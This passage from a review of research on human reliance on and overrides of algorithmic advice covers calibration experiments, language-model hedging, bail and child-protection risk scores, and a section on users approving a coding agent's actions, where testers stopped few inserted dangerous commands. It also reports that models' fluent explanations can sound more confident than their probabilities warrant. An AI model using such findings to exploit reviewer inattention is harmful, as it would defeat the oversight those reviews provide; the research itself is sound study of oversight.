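Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that each had a missing panel to work out. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer, which differed from theirs in 206 cases. They adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of the disagreements where their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of those where it was highest. The analysis was exploratory, and Cohen and colleagues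 warn that resisting advice helps only when the advice is wrong.

These students may have resisted too much. They solved only 37% of the puzzles on their own and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. This only hints at overconfidence, because the ratings don't correspond to fixed probabilities. Explanations can apparently make people more confident in a decision without improving it. After the students had seen the AI's answer, they saw an explanation of it, either in words or as a heatmap. Their average confidence then rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

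An AI should help most where the person performs poorly and the AI performs well. *Why not both?*, the study of income predictions described earlier, tested this by choosing four profiles for each combination of human and model confidence. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the model's output.

| What people saw | Both unsure | Person unsure, model confident | Person sure, model unsure | Both confident |
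|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +5 | +22 | −3 | +4 |
| Prediction and confidence | +9 | +11 | +1 | −3 |
| The same, plus recall | +9 | +7 | −2 | −5 |
| The same, plus explanations | +6 | +8 | −3 | −5 |

In three of the four groups, the largest gain came when people were unsure and the model's confidence was high. That gain was statistically significant in every group except the one that saw recall figures without explanations. When people were sure and the model's confidence was low, its output made almost no difference.

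The largest gain, 22 points, came in the group that could not see the model's confidence. These people had more room to improve because they started with the lowest accuracy, but they evidently did not need a confidence score to benefit. They only needed to take advice when they felt unsure, provided that the model was good at those profiles. The researchers sorted profiles by how sure people generally felt about them, so the result is weaker evidence about a person who is unusually confident or doubtful about a particular case.

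### Teaching people to judge themselves

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran three studies on whether judging one's own accuracy better leads to better use of advice. All three reused Zhang and colleagues' task of predicting incomes from census profiles. In the first, 94 people stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%, before seeing a prediction from a well-calibrated system. People whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly made more mistakes, both when the system was right and when it was wrong. Ability may explain part of this link, because people who are bad at the task will often be badly calibrated and also make more mistakes of both kinds.

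The second study took the AI away and had 241 people try one of three exercises or none:

- Some had to name features of the profile that favoured the opposite answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Some could bet up to ten coins on each answer.
- Some first practised on 20 extra profiles, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident. They also saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

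All three exercises improved accuracy, but only arguing the opposite and practising with feedback improved calibration. People found arguing the opposite mentally demanding. Those who had no exercise were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups rated theirs. Asking reviewers whether they know their own limits is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

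In the third study, 57 people had the feedback training and 60 did not. Everyone then worked with the system and saw its confidence. The trained group more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the system's. They rejected correct advice less often than the untrained group, but accepted wrong advice about as often. Their final answers were more accurate than those of the untrained group and those of the system alone.

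Most of this improvement may have come before the system gave any advice. Trained participants' first answers were right on 78% of profiles, compared with 75% for the system, and seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy. When they disagreed with the system, their final answers were not significantly better than those of untrained participants. The feedback session also gave participants practice at predicting incomes, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing one's limits from the benefit of practice.

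Following the more confident side also has a drawback that training can't remove. Trained participants did worse than the others when the system was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Such cases are common even with good calibration. In the first study, they made up 7 of the 20 profiles, because the system was right on 6 of its 10 low-confidence profiles and wrong on 1 of its 10 high-confidence ones. Ma and colleagues recommend checking the system's calibration before training people to compare their confidence with it.

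### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Reviewers often don't find out whether the system was right, as with the Amsterdam applications that nobody investigated. They may then judge the system by how often its answers match theirs on cases they find obvious.

This is a reasonable method for a reviewer who really is good at those cases. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer and the system make mistakes independently. A system that is right 70% of the time will agree with the reviewer in 66% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time will agree in 82%. But if the reviewer is only guessing, every system will agree about half the time. A system that shares the reviewer's mistakes will also look better than it is.

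Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with predictions about speed dating. Participants read about two people who had met at an event and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They answered first, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer, without learning who was right. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. For 301 participants, Lu and Yin varied how often the model's prediction matched the majority answer in the pilot study (40%, 70% or 100% of these cases), while keeping its accuracy at 70%.

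Everyone then judged ten harder cases, on which all the models made identical predictions. People who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong, and rated it more accurate and competent.

The design shows how much this habit could reduce accuracy. Most people were confidently wrong on 6 of the first 20 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed only 40% of the time was right on all six, and made its own mistakes on cases that most people got right. People relied on this model least, even though it could have helped them most if they could tell which advice to take.

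In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance on the model depended on this figure, and how often they had agreed with the model no longer had a detectable effect. This supports telling reviewers in an office how accurate the system has been, although Lu and Yin note that people who rely on such a figure may ignore useful information in their agreements and disagreements with the model.

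In the third experiment, Lu and Yin tried to separate agreement on easy cases from agreement on hard ones. People relied less on a model that contradicted answers they were sure of, but only if it had mostly agreed with their other confident answers. This result is less secure because the analysis included only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most 8 of the first 12 cases. Lu and Yin excluded the rest because agreement had differed between the groups, but choosing participants by their behaviour during the experiment weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

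### Judging first or seeing the output first

In most of these experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's answer. In an office, the output is usually on the screen when the reviewer opens the file. A reviewer who knows that the system has flagged a file as possible fraud may read an odd bank balance as confirmation, and then count that impression as separate evidence. Judging the file before seeing the output prevents this, at least for the first answer.

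*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) summarises earlier work in which requiring people to decide before seeing a recommendation reduced overreliance. This requirement may also reduce useful reliance, because experts who have already put effort into a decision may pay less attention to the recommendation. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest predictions, described earlier, found a similar trade-off.

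Judging first need not take longer. One experiment covered in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* found no difference in time between the two orders, which makes sense if people have to study the case anyway. The difference would probably be larger where staff use the system's output to skip most of the file. Another experiment found that more time reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, so an office that can't change the order might get some of the benefit by allowing longer for each case.

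People can also do well when they see the AI's output from the start. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers showed 132 people distorted photographs of everyday objects, with an AI's answer and confidence beside most of them. Participants learned the right answer after every photograph. They were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, even when the AI was worse at the task than people. Their accuracy came close to an upper limit calculated by counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right.

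The researchers concluded that these participants showed no automation bias. But they compared participants with someone who accepts the AI's answer every time, so a person who accepted many answers without checking could still look unbiased. The researchers suggest that participants did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects, had to state their confidence, and got constant feedback. A benefits officer may have none of these advantages. The experiment also had no group that judged first, so it can't show which order is better.

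Reviewers sometimes can't judge a case before learning the label, because the referral reveals it. A police officer in London looks at a face only because the software has raised an alert. The DWP's blind referrals, described in the first section, avoid this problem, but they also prevent staff from using the output.

Recording the reviewer's first answer also shows an office what the reviewer would have decided alone, which it needs to know to calculate relative self-reliance and similar measures. To avoid slowing down every review, the office could use a random sample of cases and hide the machine's output in those until the reviewer has answered.

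### What a third answer adds

A forced choice between "accept" and "reject" hides how confident the reviewer was, just as a threshold hides how far a score was from the cutoff. A reviewer who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure both click "reject", and a colleague who later handles an appeal can't tell how sure the reviewer was.

A third answer can help only if something useful happens when the reviewer chooses it. Suppose an officer reviews 200 flags and makes well-calibrated estimates of how likely each is to be right: 90% for 80 flags, 55% for 40, 45% for 40 and 10% for 40. The 80 flags at 55% and 45% are the doubtful ones.

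| What happens to the 80 doubtful flags | Expected mistakes in 200 flags |
|---|---|
| The officer must accept or reject them | 48 |
| The officer marks them "unsure" and the flags stand | 52 |
| The officer marks them "unsure" and a colleague gets more documents and decides 90% of them correctly | 20 |

In the second row, answering "unsure" has the same effect as accepting the flag, and it is slightly worse than a forced choice because it discards the officer's weak but useful doubts. In the third row, there are 28 fewer mistakes than with the forced choice, but 80 more reviews.

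Whether that price is worth paying depends on a comparison like the one for a system that abstains. Let a mistake cost 1, a second review cost k, and the colleague's chance of a mistake be e. The officer should pass on a case when

chance that the officer is wrong > k + e.

If a second review costs a fifth as much as a mistake and the colleague is wrong 10% of the time, the officer should pass on any case where their own chance of being wrong is above 30%. The officer from the start of this section, who felt 80% sure but was right only 60% of the time, would keep the case because they would put the chance of a mistake at 20%, when it was actually 40%. An "unsure" button does little to help overconfident reviewers, because they don't think they need it. Reviewers who fear blame may use it for cases they could have decided well.

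Graded confidence ratings preserve more of the reviewer's judgement without requiring a second review. In both experiments by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, people submitted each answer by clicking a button for low, medium or high confidence, so the rating took no extra step. An office with such ratings could send low-confidence decisions to a colleague, or adjust the system's score to the reviewer's confidence as described earlier. It would need to check how often each reviewer is right at each level, because one reviewer's high-confidence answers may be no more accurate than another's medium-confidence answers.

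The experiments in this section all required participants to choose an answer, so they show how people combine advice with their own judgement, but not whether people would know when to decline to answer.

### The trouble with "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners who compare fingerprints or fired bullets can usually report that two marks come from the same source, that they come from different sources, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The objection to the third answer is that it can hide an error. A hypothetical test of fingerprint examiners with 200 pairs of prints shows how.

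| | "Same source" | "Different sources" | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs from the same finger | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 pairs from different fingers | 2 | 38 | 60 |

If inconclusive findings count as correct, the examiners' error rate on pairs from different fingers is 2%. It rises to 5% (2 in 40) if the tester leaves those findings out, and to 62% if they count as mistakes. An examiner who knew that inconclusive findings carried no penalty could use them for every difficult pair and score almost perfectly, then give definite answers much more readily in real cases.

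But counting every inconclusive finding as a mistake would be unfair. A smudged print may not contain enough detail to support either answer, and an examiner who admits this is doing the job properly. It would also push examiners to guess. A fairer test would report inconclusive findings separately and compare them with what other examiners made of the same pairs. If nearly everyone else correctly excluded a pair, an inconclusive finding on it looks like a missed exclusion. If nearly everyone found it inconclusive, the print was probably too poor to use. (Agreement among examiners is not proof, as Lu and Yin's confidently mistaken majorities show.)

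An inconclusive finding can itself be evidence for or against a match. In the example, examiners gave this answer for 25% of pairs from the same finger and 60% of pairs from different fingers. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, which cuts the odds of a match by more than half. An investigator who ignored it would be too suspicious of the person whose print was being compared. A benefits office could make the same mistake if its reviewers were "unsure" more often about sound applications than faulty ones, and it kept payments on hold for every "unsure" case.

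## Language models: uncertainty in words and approve-or-deny prompts

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gives its user text instead of a label or a score. A benefits officer might ask one whether a foreign pension counts as income and get back three confidently worded paragraphs. The officer then has to judge from the text how far to trust the answer.

### Four signs of doubt

A language model writes by computing a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, choosing one of those tokens and repeating the process. These probabilities are one measure of its uncertainty. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 100%. For an open question, the developer can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true".

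A developer can also measure uncertainty by agreement, asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many answers mean the same thing. Doubt can also appear in the answer's text, as a percentage or a hedge such as "I'm not sure".

These signs can disagree. Suppose 90% of the model's answers say that the pension counts as income, but half of those begin "Yes" and half begin "It does". Each opening has a probability of only 45%, although 90% of the answers agree. Agreement can also mislead, because a model trained on text that repeats a common mistake may give the same wrong answer ten times. A stated percentage is itself generated text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which asking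 a model for its confidence was less accurate than reading off its probabilities.

Chatbot users don't usually see those probabilities. An unhedged answer, like a bare label, can look the same whether the model gave it a probability of 95% or 40%. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, and warns that this leads people to rely too much on wrong answers.

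### What people make of a fluent answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. They showed 122 people a model's answers with its ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The last two columns of the table give the area under the curve for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | Answers right | Model's probabilities | People's ratings |
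|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did little better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the set probably included more hard questions than usual.

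In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording, but it also rose with length, from a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to short explanations to long ones, typically of 64 to 115 words. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

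The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's probabilities. To estimate what would happen if it did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the probability. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable.

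Matching the wording to the probabilities did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like Clara in the earlier example, they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. A hedge should be more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

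Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanation can sound more confident than the probability the model assigns to its answer. First, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, models write the explanation after the answer, so they may produce whatever text best supports the answer already given. The experiments did not test either idea.

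Fluent advice may also affect people's confidence in their own judgements. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews an experiment in which that confidence followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after people had stopped using the AI. If so, when reviewers compare their own confidence with the AI's before overriding it, their own may already partly reflect the AI's.

### "I'm not sure, but"

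Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems").

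| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no hedges, but the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones.

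Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The improvement must have come from people being more cautious about a system that was no more accurate than chance. They seem to have applied this caution to all of its answers, since people in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%). That group was also less inclined to use the system in future.

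The same hedging could make people less accurate if the AI were right more often. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, hedging would improve overall accuracy only where the hedged answers were right less than about 74% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time would therefore reduce people's accuracy by hedging at random, but it could still improve their accuracy by hedging the few answers it is likely to get wrong.

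### Highlighted words and standing warnings

A developer can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this and two other changes to advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice that was good about half the time, and answered again.

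One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another highlighted tokens in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was higher but still below about 61%. A third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. The table covers the logic questions and counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

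| Advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, but it also seemed to make them follow right advice less often. The drop, from 66% to 52%, was not statistically significant. If it was real, and right and wrong advice were equally common in these disagreements, people would have made the correct choice 57% of the time with highlighting and 55% without it. In the jar task, when the advice was better than people's own estimate, highlighting significantly reduced how often they fully adopted it, from 47% to 30%. Bo and colleagues conclude that the changes generally made people rely less on both right and wrong advice.

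Token probabilities may be a poor guide to which words a reader should check. A model may split its probability between "so" and "therefore", which would turn a harmless word red. It may then assign 95% probability to a wrong number, which would stay uncoloured. The participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between using good advice and using bad advice, and only on the logic questions. This evidence is weak because the study had just two logic questions and made 36 comparisons of this kind. The reminder was also the same for every answer, so people could not use it to decide which answers to check. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent false alarms.

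### Experts with two AI advisers

The participants in these experiments mostly lacked expert knowledge. *AI, Take the Wheel* covers two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built by different developers. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 82% afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time.

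The researchers used recordings to work out why teams revised their answers. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 55% of these decisions and confidence scores for only 2%. Teams that relied on confidence scores were right 52% of the time. One likely reason is that the agents' scores were not comparable. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

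Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players were also drawn to surface features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways too.

An AI's agreement could also mislead a team. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and a correct AI answer was available, the team failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time.

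In another part of the game, an AI could answer without human approval unless its team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, but 73% of the mutes came later than ideal. These teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI act at all, whereas people who use AI agents at work often have to approve each action separately.

### Approving an agent's actions

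Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings at the time required the user to approve every file change and every command. A long task could therefore produce dozens of requests.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, based on the company's own data. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The company believes that many users stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

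Like an override rate, the approval rate alone can't establish this. If 3% of an agent's requests are for unwanted actions, a user who refuses exactly those approves 97%, and so does a user who refuses 3% at random. A rise from 93% to 97% could result from better agents, less attentive users or a change in which actions need approval.

A better test is to insert dangerous commands and count how many the reviewers stop. In a test Anthropic ran this way, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the developer site Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session but 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In August 2026, Anthropic made this kind of automated review the default on several paid plans.

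These figures are much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%. But they come from a company with a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, and a classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands but also blocked 1% of safe ones, about 92% of the commands it blocked would be safe.

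Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

### What an approval request leaves out

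If a system asks for approval before every file change and every command, users can't tell how risky an action is from the fact that they were asked. They can still judge the command itself, but only if they understand what it will do.

Adding the model's confidence would not be enough, because the right decision also depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose a needless refusal wastes one minute. By the cost-based rule from the first section, a user who could undo a bad edit in four minutes should refuse it when the chance of harm is above 20%. If a command might delete the only copy of a week's work (2,400 minutes), the user should refuse it when the chance is above about 0.04%. If the agent is 99% sure that each action is safe, the user should therefore approve the edit but refuse the command.

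A more useful request would show what the action could destroy, whether the user could undo it, and whether it falls within the task the user set. The agent could also skip requests for actions that are easy to undo, so that users see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. Users would then rely more on the agent's judgement of what is easy to undo, and they would rarely see the cases it got wrong.

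## Overrides in courts, child protection, policing and public services

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers and cases with known answers. Judges and public officials usually know more about the work than volunteers do, may have evidence that the system lacks, and may be blamed if a decision goes wrong. Several courts and agencies have records of how often their staff depart from a system's output, and researchers have used some of these records to estimate whether the departures helped.

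### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score is based on county records and estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or referred again. If the score for placement was 18 or higher, the screen also showed the label "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

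A technical fault made some scores wrong for more than a year. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some calls had been wrongly flagged and others wrongly left unflagged.

Staff overrode about a third of the flags, even though they needed approval to do so. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Of the calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. For scores that were too high, a similar pattern appeared only at the top of the scale.

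The staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed. If the fault made the system count a family's earlier cases as zero, a worker who looked up the family could see those cases. An error would be much harder to spot if the records were right and the prediction turned out to be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one, whatever later happened to the child.

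There is some evidence that these departures improved decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But most of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation, which means many families may have been investigated partly because of a software fault.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

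The figures on services cover only the calls that staff chose to investigate. As with the rejected loan applicants discussed earlier, the county may never learn whether the other families needed help. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means recorded outcomes.

Bail decisions have the same problem. A court can see whether a defendant released before trial misses a hearing or is arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

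Suppose a tool recommends jailing 100 defendants. The judge releases 60 of them, and 18 of those miss court or are arrested again. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 might have done the same if released, so the tool was right about between 18 and 58 of the 100. The judge probably released the defendants who seemed safest, so the 30% rate among them may not apply to those who were jailed.

A court can check what happened after a lenient override, but not after a harsh one. Researchers have tried to address this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges, or by randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation.

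### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) took the first approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studying 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The highest score for a new arrest always produced a recommendation to detain. The report also listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

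Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because only about 16% of cases came with a recommendation to detain, judges overrode the tool to detain someone slightly more often than to release someone, in roughly 10 versus 9 of every 100 cases.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides helped by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges wouldn't count as inaccurate just for being more or less lenient than the algorithm's designers. They still needed to know how often defendants with low risk scores would get into trouble if the court released all of them.

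Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, 14% of those released commit misconduct when judges release 70%, 16% when judges release 80%, and 18% when judges release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 20% for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation at many score cut-offs. Without it, simple best-case and worst-case assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

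With it, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, human discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age and other demographic traits, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. Their better results seem to have come from information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also gave too much weight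 to things that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

A court could not let only the best judges override, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them. The comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The city's law directs them to do so, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct, but a judge with other aims could look less skilled than she is.

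### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge chose between releasing someone on a signature and demanding cash bail. Researchers randomised whether the judge received advice based on the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history. The tool gives two six-point scores, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with some local considerations to produce a recommendation.

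According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. The trial tested the printout as a whole, so it can't show whether the judge responded to the graded scores, the violence flag or the recommendation.

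The table compares departures from the two tools' advice. The Dane County percentages are calculated from the published counts. "Stricter advice" means detention in the city and cash bail in Dane County.

| | Departed from stricter advice | Departed from lenient advice | Departed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, advice shown | 54% | 12% | 18% |
| Dane County, advice shown | 48% | 11% | 24% |
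| Dane County, advice not shown | 57% | 15% | 30% |

The last row gives a baseline that most agencies don't have, which is how often judges' decisions differ from the tool's recommendation when they haven't seen it. In Dane County this was 30% of cases, and showing judges the recommendation lowered it by only about 6 percentage points. The share of people given cash bail stayed at about 25%.

The advice did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the tool had decided alone, it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would not have committed a new crime. The judge clearly did better than the tool if a needless demand for cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. With less weight on needless bail, the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool did not clearly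 do better under any weighting they tried. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge. The researchers describe these results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim.

### How both results can hold

The two studies compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a court should replace its judges with an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold until it released as many people as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's original recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases.

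An imaginary group of 100 defendants, 25 of whom would be arrested again if released on a signature, shows how much this can matter.

| Who decides | Given cash bail | Needlessly given it | Released and arrested again | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at its own threshold | 36 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The tool is slightly better than the judge at ranking defendants by risk, so it wins when both give cash bail to the same number. It loses when it uses its own threshold, which is too strict if both mistakes are equally bad. A judge can therefore improve on a tool's recommendations while being worse than the tool at telling people apart. (Nobody has shown that this was the case in Dane County.)

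The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from the written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little private information to add. The Dane County judge had information beyond the tool's inputs, and the law required the judge to consider ties to the community. Angelova and colleagues found large differences between judges, which a trial showing no average benefit does not rule out.

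Showing advice often has little effect on decisions, which is compatible with both studies. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

### Laypeople with the same kind of score

Volunteers who had no private information also did worse than an algorithm. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people recruited online each read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Some also saw a model's estimate, shown in the same steps without a threshold or label.

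People who saw the model's estimates were less accurate than the model. More confident participants tended to be less accurate. The descriptions added only race and gender to the facts the model had used, so participants had little that could justify departing from its estimates. The model's influence on participants to raise their estimates was 26% stronger for Black defendants, and participants were 36% more likely to go above the model's figure for those defendants. In their second study, described earlier, Green and Chen found racial bias in how people used the model in every presentation they tested.

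Green and Chen avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using only defendants whom courts had released. This gave them a correct answer for every case, but it left out the people whom judges had thought too risky to release, and real judges have to decide about those people too.

### Parole officers near a threshold

In Georgia, an algorithm gives each person leaving prison on parole a risk score from 1 to 10. The recommended supervision level is standard for scores of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 or 10. The parole officer can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a threshold (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers overrode the recommendation for 2,195 of them, or 26%.

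People whom officers supervised more strictly than the algorithm recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested over three years, depending on what the analysis controlled for. People supervised less strictly than recommended were rearrested about as often as those whose officers followed the algorithm. If these are real effects, the strict overrides prevented crime and the lenient ones saved staff time without leading to more arrests.

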